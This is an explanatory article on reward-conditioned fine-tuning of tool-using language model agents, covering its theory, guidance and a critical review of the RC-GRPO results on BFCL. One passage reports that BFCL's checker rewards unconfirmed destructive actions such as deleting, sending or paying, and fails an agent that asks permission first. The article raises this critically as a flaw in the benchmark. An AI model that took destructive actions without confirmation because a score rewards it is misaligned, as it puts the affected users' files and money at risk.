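# Reward-conditioned fine-tuning for tool-using language model agents

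## What reward-conditioned fine-tuning is and why failed runs are kept

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning trains language model agents on both successful and failed attempts at a task. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools (such as a file system command, a calculator or a web search), reading the results and deciding what to do next. Before training, the developer adds a reward token to the prompt of each recorded attempt. This token is a short piece of text that states how the attempt ended. The model learns to produce both kinds of attempt, each in response to its own token. Users later put the success token in the prompt, hoping to get the behaviour that went with it in training.

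The more common practice is to train only on successful runs and discard the rest. Keeping failed runs needs a justification, because training on them deliberately teaches the model how to get things wrong.

### One task and its score

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark for tool calling. Some of its tasks run over several turns on simulated services. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these tasks, which takes place in a simulated file system. The user first asks for a list of everything in the current directory, including hidden files, and the agent calls `ls`. The user then asks the agent to move log.txt from the workspace directory into a new directory called archive. The agent enters workspace with `cd` and moves the file with `mv`. Finally, the user asks where the word "Error"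 occurs in log.txt, so the agent enters archive with `cd` and searches the file with `grep`. The full record of the three requests, the five calls and what each call returned is a trajectory, or run.

A checker then turns the run into a number. Zhong and colleagues multiply two yes-or-no tests:

R(run) = R_state × R_action

R_state is 1 if the file system ends up the same as it does after the benchmark's reference solution. R_action is 1 if every required call appears somewhere in the run with the right arguments, in any order. Both tests are necessary. Searching a file changes nothing on disk, so an agent that skipped a required `grep` could still leave the file system in the correct state, and only R_action would detect the omission. An agent that moves one file and deletes another, as requested, but then recreates the deleted file has made every required call, yet it fails R_state and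 scores 0. There is no partial credit, so a run with four good calls and a bad one scores 0, the same as a run that does nothing.

A score of 1 is only as reliable as the checker that assigns it. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the code of BFCL's own multi-turn checker, which compares states after every user turn and looks for the reference results among the agent's results. The checker doesn't penalize extra calls, so an agent that deletes a file and recreates it passes, as does one that leaves the file alone. An agent that stops to ask permission before deleting fails the turn, because the user is a script and never answers. In the benchmark's base category, 322 of 734 reference turns include a destructive action, such as deleting, sending or paying for something, and none of these actions follows a confirmation. The reward that Zhong and colleagues use also ignores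 surplus calls that leave the final state unchanged. "Successful" and "failed" therefore mean only that a run passed or failed a particular check, and a failed run can be more prudent than a successful one.

### Training on the successes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to predict the tokens of example outputs, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model reads a run from the beginning, gives a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that really came next. The quantity to minimise is

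loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is everything before it (requests, earlier calls, tool results) and π is the probability the model assigns.

Only the agent's own tokens count towards this sum. *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) computes the loss this way when fine-tuning agents. *GEAR* (2026) does the equivalent in reinforcement learning for agents, keeping tool outputs in the context but excluding them from the training signal. A directory listing, for example, comes from the file system, and the agent has to read it. An agent that had learned to predict listings might skip reading the real ones. In the log.txt task, the loss is computed on the five calls and any reasoning the agent wrote around them.

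An expert trajectory is a successful run, produced by a person or a stronger model, that a developer uses as a demonstration. Filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is SFT on successful runs alone. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) precisely describes its target as the distribution of actions taken in runs that end in success. This includes every action in those runs, so if an agent looked through three irrelevant directories before succeeding, the model learns to do that too.

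### What the filter throws away

Wang and colleagues say that over 80% of the data from typical agent data collection is discarded because the runs failed, but they base this on preliminary observations and give no breakdown. Fewer runs failed in their own collection. In the first round, they generated runs with GPT-3.5, which solved 44% of the problems in GSM8K (school mathematics), 41% of those in HotpotQA (questions that need several look-ups) and 68% of those in StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions). By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, completed only 11.25% of Zhong and colleagues' held-out BFCL tasks before any training on BFCL, so nearly nine in ten of its runs would be discarded. The 80% figure therefore seems about right for a weak model on hard tasks but too high for a strong model on easy ones.

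When a run fails, the natural response is to run the model again, but each round adds fewer successes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, the second round solved another 8% of the questions and the third another 4%. Roughly 2,000 questions were still unsolved after two rounds, and the third solved 170 of them. They extrapolate that the total solved would probably never pass 60%, even with an infinite budget. A stronger model than GPT-3.5 would raise that limit, though its developers would presumably also give it harder questions.

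Filtering out failed runs makes the training set smaller and also biases it towards what the model could already do. The questions that never produce a success are the hard ones, and filtering removes them from training entirely.

Failed runs usually contain some correct steps. Suppose the agent in the log.txt task lists the directory, enters workspace, and then copies the file instead of moving it. The first two calls were right, but filtering out the failed run discards them along with the mistake.

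### The same request under two labels

The simplest remedy is unlabelled mixing, which returns the failures to the training set without marking them as failures. In a second example from Zhong and colleagues, the user asks the agent to find analysis_report.csv and move it to archive. In one run the agent calls `mv`. In the other it calls `cp`, a mistake they describe as common, which leaves the original file in place. The two histories are identical up to that call, so a model that fits both examples as well as possible will give each command a probability of one half, even though `cp` is wrong.

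Reward-conditioned fine-tuning removes the conflict by adding a line to the end of the user's first message:

| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find analysis_report.csv and move it to archive | The same |
| Added line | Reward goal, followed by the high_reward token | Reward goal, followed by the low_reward token |
| Agent's call | `mv` analysis_report.csv to archive | `cp` analysis_report.csv to archive |
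| Score | 1, once the rest of the task is also done | 0: the original file remains and the required `mv` is missing |

The loss changes by one symbol:

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ, r)

with r standing for the reward token. The token belongs to the prompt, so the model never has to predict it. Training pushes just as hard towards `cp` as towards `mv`, but towards `cp` only when r is low_reward. What the two runs have in common, such as the file name, the destination and the format of a valid call, gets practice under both tokens. If failures do help, this shared part is a plausible place for the help to come from.

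In deployment the agent sees only the high-reward token. Zhong and colleagues run their finished agent that way, and Wang and colleagues, who use a plain sentence as the label, likewise keep only the sentence that requests a correct solution. The low-reward token can still be useful during training. For example, the second training stage of RC-GRPO uses both tokens to get varied attempts for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each run against other runs on the same prompt. But because a product shouldn't produce the low-reward behaviour, training on failed runs helps the deployed agent only if it improves behaviour under the high-reward token.

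### Where the idea came from

Reward conditioning predates tool-using language models. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Two papers described it independently in December 2019.

Standard reinforcement learning methods learn to predict rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the model the reward as an input instead, in a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and using ordinary supervised learning to teach it the matching actions. The commands are added after the trial, by treating the reward the agent collected between two moments as the reward it was told to get. One trial of 1,000 steps gives about half a million training examples, one for each pair of moments. Schmidhuber also noted that deleting the less rewarding trials saves computation, but the model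 may then lose the ability to follow commands for low reward.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) argued in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that poor runs are worth keeping because actions that lead to mediocre results are optimal supervision for a mediocre policy, a policy being the rule by which an agent picks its actions. They conditioned one version of their method on the total reward still to come and another on the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the average from the same situation. The advantage version worked better, but they acknowledged that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time. They also multiplied the reward input into the network's intermediate layers to keep the network from ignoring it, a safeguard that a reward token in a language model's prompt lacks.

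Two years later, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) used the architecture behind GPT. Its model reads a sequence of desired returns, situations and actions and predicts the next action. At test time the user sets the desired return, for instance 1 for success or 0 for failure. One experiment resembles the agent setting quite closely, although it uses a toy grid world. The agent must pick up a key in one room and later reach a door in another, and it gets a reward only if it does both. Trained on 10,000 runs of random actions, the return-conditioned model succeeded 94.6% of the time. Imitating all the runs without return labels succeeded 1.6% of the time, and imitating only the successful runs 95.1%, so the labels made the mixed data useful, but filtering out the failures worked about as well.

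The results were different with little data. Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of a large collection of Atari play, and their model scored 267.5 in the game Breakout. Imitating only the best tenth of the data scored 28.5, and imitating all of it without reward labels scored 138.9. The three training runs varied a great deal, and in Qbert, another of the four games, imitation without labels did slightly better than their model. Still, the results fit the idea that failures are worth keeping mainly when successes are scarce.

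*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) classifies both filtering and conditioning as reinforcement learning via supervised learning, along with methods that give better runs more weight. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents them the same way.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) then applied reward conditioning to text generation in *Quark*. They had GPT-2 write continuations, scored them for toxicity, sorted them into five equal groups and put a different reward token before each group's texts. They trained on all five groups, generated new text under the best token, and repeated the cycle. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added the labels during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and found that this gave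 the best trade-off of the five training objectives they compared. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the procedure, which puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of the training documents, then samples with "good" as the prefix and the probability of "bad" set to zero.

The most recent work applies reward conditioning to tool-using agents. Wang and colleagues labelled runs in plain words for agents with a calculator or a search engine, and Zhong and colleagues used special tokens for multi-turn tool calling. These agents usually get less reward information than models in earlier work. A game return can take many values, and Decision Transformer lowers its target return as rewards arrive. Lu and colleagues used five reward levels for a single piece of text. A tool-using agent usually gets one bit for a whole run of calls,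 which is not enough to identify the call that went wrong.

### What the experiments have to show

Comparing filtered fine-tuning with training on the same successes plus some failures tests whether the failures help. When work on agents began, it was not obvious whether they would. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which failed runs made agents worse, and they attribute the difference from their own results to the quantity and quality of the failures.

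An agent trained on labelled runs might improve simply because it has seen more tool calls, error messages and hard questions. Testing whether the labels themselves help requires comparing training with and without them on exactly the same mix of successful and failed runs.

The token gap measures how much the token controls what the agent does at test time. It is the success rate under the high-reward token minus the rate under the low-reward token, for the same model on the same tasks. If the agent has improved but the gap is near zero, that would suggest that the failures were useful and the model was ignoring the token. A wide gap does not prove that the agent is better than filtered fine-tuning would have made it, because the gap could come entirely from the low-reward token making the agent worse.

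## What theory says conditioning on reward can teach

If a model had unlimited labelled runs and fit them perfectly, the failed runs would contribute nothing to its behaviour under the high-reward token. This follows from elementary probability. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, some of which could allow failures to help. Guidance, a way of sampling from the trained model, uses the failures directly.

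### The target

At some point in a run the agent has to choose its next call. Let h be the history up to that point and P(a | h) the share of training runs that continue with call a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the share of call a among the runs that went on to succeed:

P(a | h, success) = P(a | h) × P(success | h, a) / P(success | h)

The first factor is how common the call is in the data. The second is how often runs succeeded after making it. The divisor is how often runs succeeded from that point, whatever they did next. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for any level of return.

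For example, suppose an agent has to find a document and can make one of two search calls. Call A accounts for 30% of the runs and finds the document 80% of the time. Call B accounts for the other 70% and finds it 20% of the time. Nothing else matters to the score, and whether a given search works is a matter of chance. In 1,000 runs:

| | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 700 |
| Successes | 240 | 140 |
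| Failures | 60 | 560 |
| Share of all successes (high-reward target) | 63% | 37% |
| Share of all failures (low-reward target) | 10% | 90% |

The 63% is 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.38, where 0.38 is the overall success rate. An agent that follows the high-reward target succeeds 58% of the time, which is better than the 38% in the data but well short of the 80% it would get by always choosing A. Under the low-reward token it succeeds 26% of the time. A perfectly trained agent would therefore have a token gap of 32 points and still make the worse call more than a third of the time under the high-reward token.

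Collecting new runs from the improved agent and training again would raise A's share to 87%, and a third round would raise it to 96%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses how quickly success conditioning converges.

### Filtering has the same target

Filtered fine-tuning on these runs would keep the 240 successes with A and the 140 with B, and it would also learn to choose A 63% of the time. Its target, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* defines it, is the mix of actions in successful runs, and the formula above gives exactly that mix. The loss for reward-conditioned fine-tuning splits into two sums:

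loss = −Σ(successes) log π(a | h, high) − Σ(failures) log π(a | h, low)

If the model can fit each token independently, the failures affect only the second sum, and a deployed agent never uses what the model learns from that sum.

So any benefit from failed runs must come from a real model fitting both sums with the same weights and limited data. What the model learns from failed runs, or simply the extra training, may improve representations that it also uses under the high-reward token.

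Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare conditioning with filtering and expect conditioning to do better when the discarded runs contain useful information about how the environment works. But their bounds don't establish this. If one run in ten succeeds, the error bound for conditioning grows by a factor of 10, because the share of successes is in its denominator. The bound for filtering grows by a factor of about 1.8, because filtering has only a tenth of the runs to learn from. Both bounds are upper limits and may be far from the real errors, so the case for conditioning depends on how well the model generalises from one token to the other.

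Simulated control tasks provide some evidence for such generalisation. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) compared a single network that handles every label with separate networks for each. The shared network generally did better, which they think is likely due to shared representations. However, Emmons and colleagues found that conditioned policies usually needed larger networks than is standard in imitation learning, which they explain by the need to represent the poor behaviours as well as the good one. They used small two-layer networks, so a language model with billions of parameters presumably has less trouble with this.

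### When an expert wrote the successes

The formula uses P(success | h, a) as a measure of how good a call is, which is reasonable if the same agent produced the successes and the failures. But Zhong and colleagues built their training set from 800 successful runs taken from the benchmark's reference solutions and 800 failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B, so a run's reward also identifies its source.

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B has a harmless habit, such as listing a directory before entering it, that appears in half of its runs but never in the reference solutions. The training set doesn't include Qwen's own successful runs, which might have shown that the habit does no harm, so every training run with the habit is a failure. The formula therefore gives the habit a success rate of zero, and the agent will learn to avoid it when conditioned on the high-reward token.

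In such a dataset, the high-reward token means "imitate the reference solutions". That may be a good target, and ordinary SFT on the same solutions has the same one, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A wide token gap would show that the model can tell two authors apart and write like either of them, but not that it has learned what makes a call succeed. The token might also matter less as a run goes on, since after a few calls the history already shows which author the model is imitating.

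Developers can avoid the problem by also giving the high-reward token to the model's own successes, or by taking all the runs from one model. Wang and colleagues' first-round runs from GPT-3.5 included both successes and failures, so the label reveals less about which model produced a run.

### Guidance

The successes alone are not enough to tell which search call works better. A has 240 and B has 140, but the counts would be the same if both calls worked 38% of the time and the agents had simply tried A more often (632 runs against 368). Only the failures distinguish the two cases, since B fails 560 times in the original example and 228 times in this one.

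Guidance uses that difference. It was first a technique for image generators, and Frans and colleagues adapted it to choosing actions. In the pass-or-fail case, it raises the success term to a power w:

π_w(a | h) ∝ P(a | h) × P(success | h, a)^w

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the search example, the power has a large effect:

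| Power w | Share of call A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitate all the data) | 30% | 38% |
| 1 (plain conditioning) | 63% | 58% |
| 2 | 87% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% |

The developer doesn't need a separate model to estimate the chance of success. By Bayes' rule, that chance is proportional to P(a | h, success) / P(a | h), and one model can supply both probabilities if it has trained with and without the label. Frans and colleagues drop the label from a random tenth of their training examples for this purpose. For a language model, the calculation uses the scores that the model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

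guided score = score without label + w × (score with high-reward label − score without label)

Guidance works only if the training set includes failures, because the unlabelled version has to learn from them to differ from the labelled one. If the set held only successes, the scores with and without the label would be the same, and guidance would do nothing.

*GATS* (2024) applies the same formula to agents with discrete actions and reports consistent improvements. It uses a language instruction in place of the reward label and the equivalent of w = 1.5. Guidance can also contrast the high-reward prompt with a negative one, which for a tool-using agent could be the low-reward token. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this version for language models but notes that few developers use guidance when running them. A drawback is that each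 new token requires two calculations, one for each prompt.

Frans and colleagues prove that, given exact probabilities, guidance can't make the agent worse than the data. First, giving more weight to actions with better expected outcomes can't lower the average outcome of a single choice. Second, by a classic result in reinforcement learning, an agent that makes this change in every situation does at least as well overall. The theorem compares the guided agent with the data, so it doesn't guarantee that w = 3 beats w = 1 in a run of many steps. P(success | h, a) is the probability of success if the rest of the run proceeds as it did in the data, and a strongly guided agent will proceed differently.

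In practice the probabilities are estimates, and a high power magnifies their errors. Suppose the model gives an odd call a probability of 0.1% without the label and, because of a fitting error, 1% with it. The ratio is 10, so w = 3 multiplies the call's weight by 1,000. If this call were available alongside A and B, the agent would make it about a quarter of the time. Frans and colleagues saw performance decline in some tasks once w was too high, probably because the agent had moved too far from its data.

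Their results are encouraging overall, though all come from simulations. In tasks where an agent must reach a goal, they used the goal as the label and compared w = 3 with plain conditioning. With w = 3, the success rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in moving a cube using camera images, but fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. Most tasks improved, but several of the hardest stayed at or near zero.

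In a language model, guiding each token separately is different from guiding the probability of the whole run, because the model rescales its probabilities after every token. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies guidance to robots, treats the whole-run formula as an idealisation for a similar reason.

### When conditioning reaches its target

Zhong and colleagues' own propositions concern how much rewards vary during the later GRPO stage. For the question of whether an agent achieves the return in its prompt, the main theorem is Brandfonbrener and colleagues'. It has three conditions:

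- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a share α of the runs in the data achieved the target return.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the result of an action differs from a fixed, predictable result with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target return falls by the amount of each reward as it arrives. With a single reward at the end of the run, the same token can stay in place throughout.

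If the run has H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, then

target return − actual average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

When ε is zero, the agent reaches its target exactly. The conditioned agent in the search example fell short, succeeding only 58% of the time, because chance decided those searches. If A's failures had all come from the agent's own later mistakes, the high-reward token would steer it away from them at the later calls. With enough data, the agent would always succeed, whether it began with A or B.

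A simulated file system with a scripted user is close to deterministic, so BFCL suits the theorem better than a live website would. The guarantee weakens quickly once there is any randomness. With five calls, a 1% chance of a surprise on each call, and successes in 38% of the data, the bound is about 1.16, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible score is 1. If the chance is 0.1%, the bound is about 0.12.

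Coverage is the more serious obstacle for a tool-using agent. The starting situation includes the user's request, and the data contain no successful runs for a new request. The theorem applies only to requests already in the data, so performance on new ones depends on how well the model generalises.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to continuous rewards and safety costs. It shows that the gap between target and actual return consists of a small bias and a random part that shrinks as the number of runs grows. The trained models still missed their safety targets, some by being too risky and others by being too cautious.

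### Lucky successes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which chance can make reward conditioning perform badly even with unlimited data. In one, with their ε set to 0.1, the agents that produce the data choose a good action 10% of the time and a bad action 90% of the time. The good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. Both actions therefore produce the same number of successes, so an agent conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds in 50% of runs, but would succeed in 90% if it always chose the good action.

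In another of their examples, conditioning on the highest return does worse than imitating all the data. One action always earns 0.9, and the other earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The agents in the data choose each equally often. Only the second action ever earns 1, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Imitating all the data would average 0.5.

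Conditioning on a pass-or-fail label can't backfire in this way, because the chance of success is what the designer wants to maximise, and Frans and colleagues' theorem applies with w = 1. The resulting policy may fall far short of the best one, but in the ideal case it won't do worse than the data. This guarantee is lost when designers use several reward levels and condition on the top one, because an action can make the top level more likely while lowering the average reward.

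An agent can get lucky even in a deterministic environment. On yes-or-no questions such as those in StrategyQA, an agent that guesses without searching could be right about half the time. Suppose three quarters of the runs guess, and the remaining quarter look the answer up and get it right 90% of the time. Guesses then make up 62.5% of the successes, so an agent trained on these runs mostly learns to guess when given the high-reward token, and one trained with filtered fine-tuning would learn the same behavior.

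### Successes that are too rare

A target return can be achievable but almost never appear in the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the agent first chooses between two branches. The better branch gives more reward per correct action, but agents in the data take the correct action there only 10% of the time. In the other branch, they take the correct action half the time, for half the reward. Most moderate returns come from the worse branch, so a policy conditioned on them tends to choose it. Only very high returns indicate the better branch, and for a task of H steps, seeing one takes on the order of 10^(H/2) runs, or ten billion runs for 20 steps. Dynamic programming, which works out the value of each step from the value of the next, needs only enough examples of the individual steps.

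They also tested this in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The data were random walks. Each step in the goal region gave a reward of 1, but each step in the ring around it gave −1, so almost any walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal. Return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the agents did well.

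Tool-calling tasks can easily have the same problem. An agent that gets each of ten necessary calls right 60% of the time completes all ten in about one run in 165. The obvious remedy is to add expert trajectories. In a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioning did well on just 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations. But if all the successes come from experts and all the failures from the model, the reward label again identifies who produced the trajectory.

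### Joining parts of different runs

Suppose that in one run the agent finds the right file but copies it instead of moving it. In another, it starts in the right directory and moves the file correctly. Joining the first half of the first run to the second half of the second, which researchers call stitching, would solve a task that neither run solved from the beginning. Dynamic programming can do this because it scores a step by the situation it leads to. Conditioning on reward uses the outcome of the whole run, and no run in the data started where the first one did and ended in success.

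Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. Models that take the whole history as input, as tool-using language models do, are at a particular disadvantage. In one simulated maze, the data contained some runs that left the starting point without reaching the goal and others that reached it from a nearby point. A conditioned network given only the current position nearly matched dynamic programming. Decision Transformer, which also receives the earlier steps, failed completely because those steps matched the beginning of an unsuccessful run, which it then continued.

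Newer evidence is less discouraging. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) reports that methods trained on the outcomes of whole runs stitch in some settings, often about as well as methods that build up estimates step by step. Larger models stitched better. The experiments used small, purpose-built environments, but the results make it harder to assume that a large pretrained model can't combine what it learned from separate runs.

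Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the consistency condition and set the target return at each step to the best that any run in the data achieved from that situation onwards, even if the current run began badly. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy from plain conditioning. They also describe a relabelling procedure that works backwards through the runs and replaces each step's return with the best available by switching to another run. In a deterministic environment, repeating this H − 1 times yields the best policy that the data cover.

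Liu and colleagues' simpler version had mixed results. It scored a total of 602 across nine simulated locomotion datasets, against 524 for ordinary conditioning with the best of three fixed targets. Expert performance is about 100 points on each dataset. On a medium-sized maze where agents have to join parts of different runs, the simpler version scored 0.5 out of 100 and ordinary conditioning scored 0.2. Adding dynamic programming raised the score to about 50. Liu and colleagues say that randomness remains an open problem for the whole family of methods.

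### One label for a whole run

If a run has nine correct calls and one mistake, all ten calls get the low-reward token. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to move report.csv to an archive and delete temp.log. The agent makes one call, which correctly moves report.csv, and then stops without deleting temp.log. The model therefore learns the correct call as an example of low-reward behaviour.

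In the ideal case this doesn't harm the deployed agent, because the failures don't affect the high-reward target. But the model also learns many correct calls under the low-reward token, which could narrow the token gap. Shared correct calls also limit guidance. If nearly all runs begin with the same correct call, its probability is almost the same with and without the label, so there is little contrast to amplify. With few runs, any contrast may be mostly noise.

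Liu and colleagues' relabelling would fix the example. Other runs succeeded by deleting temp.log after report.csv had been moved, so moving report.csv would get a high label even though this run failed. But relabelling requires detecting when two runs have reached the same situation. A program can compare two file systems and check which required calls the agent has already made. It is much harder to decide whether two long conversations, with different reasoning and search results, are equivalent. Kumar and colleagues' advantage labels avoid that comparison by grading each action separately, but they require a reliable estimate of how well an average action would have done at the same point.

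## The tool-calling experiment with high- and low-reward tokens

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-turn tool calling and raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 11% to 85%. In their preprint, dated February 4, 2026, they attribute the gain to reward tokens, which they used in both fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came with the change to the fine-tuning stage. That change also gave the model more data and more training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens.

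### The two training stages

The multi-turn part of BFCL has 800 tasks in four categories of 200. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) describes the categories as variations on the same scenarios. In the base and long-context categories, the agent has everything it needs. In the missing-function category, a required tool is unavailable for one turn. In the missing-parameter category, the user doesn't give a required value until the next turn.

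Stage 1 is reward-conditioned fine-tuning on BFCL's 800 reference solutions, one per task, and 800 failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B. In the failed runs, the model chose wrong tools, filled in wrong arguments or stopped too early. Zhong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which left 1,440 examples for training. They trained the model for five passes (epochs) through these examples.

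The paper is inconsistent about where the token goes. The method description puts it before each of the agent's turns, but the data examples put it once, at the end of the first user message.

Stage 2 is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The agent attempts each training task five times. Before each attempt, the training program adds a random reward token to the prompt, choosing the high-reward token with probability p = 0.5 to match its share of the Stage 1 data. The attempt then passes or fails based on the final state and required calls, regardless of the token.

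### How GRPO learns from a group of runs

GRPO compares the five attempts with one another. If run j has reward Rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − μ) / (σ + a tiny constant)

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The constant prevents division by zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many of the five runs succeeded:

| Successes out of 5 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
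|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

Training raises the probability of runs with positive advantages and lowers that of runs with negative ones. For each group it maximises

(1/5) Σⱼ min(ρⱼAⱼ, clip(ρⱼ, 0.8, 1.2) × Aⱼ) − 0.1 × KL

Here ρⱼ is the run's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function replaces ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit, so that a single batch can't change the model too much. KL measures how much the current model differs from the model at the end of Stage 1.

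If all five runs succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the part of the update that depends on reward vanishes. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) notes the same effect for agents with pass-or-fail rewards.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N runs contains both outcomes, when each run succeeds with probability q:

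P(mixed group) = 1 − (1 − q)^N − q^N

For groups of five, this is 94% when q is 50%, 41% when q is 10% or 90%, and 5% when q is 1% or 99%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds that the learning signal is strongest when half the runs succeed.

Uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are common in practice. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models to call tools. Only around 20% of the prompts produced any variation in reward. Many of the others were tasks the model already solved every time.

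Zhong and colleagues expected ordinary SFT to make this worse, because a model trained only on expert trajectories may assign so much probability to the expert's path that its five attempts are nearly identical. To counter this, they used the two tokens to make the attempts differ.

### Results

Zhong and colleagues compared two ways of doing each stage, on two models. The table gives accuracy on the 80 test tasks, with the number of tasks completed in brackets:

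| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25% (9) | 0% (0) |
| SFT, then plain GRPO | 48.75% (39) | 35.00% (28) |
| SFT, then GRPO with tokens | 46.25% (37) | 35.00% (28) |
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning, then plain GRPO | 73.75% (59) | 46.25% (37) |
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning, then GRPO with tokens | 85.00% (68) | 48.75% (39) |

They report no accuracy after Stage 1 alone, under the low-reward token or without a token, so the token gap is unknown.

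Adding reward tokens during GRPO had no effect on a model that had started with ordinary SFT. This makes sense, because such a model had not been trained on the tokens before and had not learned to behave differently under each. After reward-conditioned fine-tuning, adding the tokens during GRPO let Qwen solve nine more tasks and LLaMA two more.

The change to Stage 1 mattered more. With plain GRPO in both cases, replacing SFT with reward-conditioned fine-tuning gained 20 tasks for Qwen and nine for LLaMA. The total gain from full training over SFT followed by plain GRPO was 29 tasks for Qwen and 11 for LLaMA.

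With 80 test tasks, chance alone can produce sizeable differences. These are 95% confidence intervals for each change, calculated from the counts above as if each agent had faced a separate set of tasks:

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B, in points | LLaMA-3.1-8B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning instead of SFT, then plain GRPO | +25 (10 to 39) | +11 (−4 to 26) |
| Tokens added to GRPO after reward-conditioned fine-tuning | +11 (−1 to 24) | +3 (−13 to 18) |
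| Tokens added to GRPO after SFT | −3 (−18 to 13) | 0 (−15 to 15) |

Only Qwen's gain from the new Stage 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero. The agents faced the same 80 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the paper gives only totals. Qwen's nine-task gain from tokens during GRPO would be significant at the usual 5% level if the agent trained with tokens failed no more than four tasks that the other agent solved. LLaMA's two-task gain wouldn't be significant no matter which tasks each agent solved.

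The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Zhong and colleagues analyse one training log for each of the four ways of training Qwen and report no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different agents from the same starting point, so a second run of each method might have changed the ranking of the two best agents.

Evaluation also adds noise. When Liu, Qian and colleagues tested five untrained models with ten random seeds each, multi-turn BFCL scores varied by up to about 3 points, which is as large as LLaMA's whole gain from reward tokens during GRPO.

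LLaMA's starting score is also odd. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports about 33% accuracy on multi-turn BFCL for a model it lists as Llama-8B. The setup was different and the model version may be too, but a model with anything like that ability would almost never fail 80 tasks in a row. LLaMA may have been writing its calls in a format that Zhong and colleagues' system couldn't read. If so, part of its later improvement came from learning the format.

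### What else changed in Stage 1

The 20-task gain for Qwen would be good evidence for reward-conditioned fine-tuning if the two versions of Stage 1 had differed only in the failed runs and their labels. They also differed in the amount of training:

| | SFT | Reward-conditioned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the training set | 720 successes | 720 successes, 720 failures |
| Reward tokens | None | One per run |
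| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Total runs processed | 1,440 | 7,200 |
| Expert runs among them | 1,440 | 3,600 |
| Weight updates, at 16 runs each | 90 | 450 |

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning went through every expert solution five times instead of twice and used five times as many weight updates. Ninety updates is not many for learning a benchmark's tools and conventions. The longer training could explain some or all of the 20-task gain. Zhong and colleagues may have stopped SFT after two epochs because further training hurt performance, but they don't say so.

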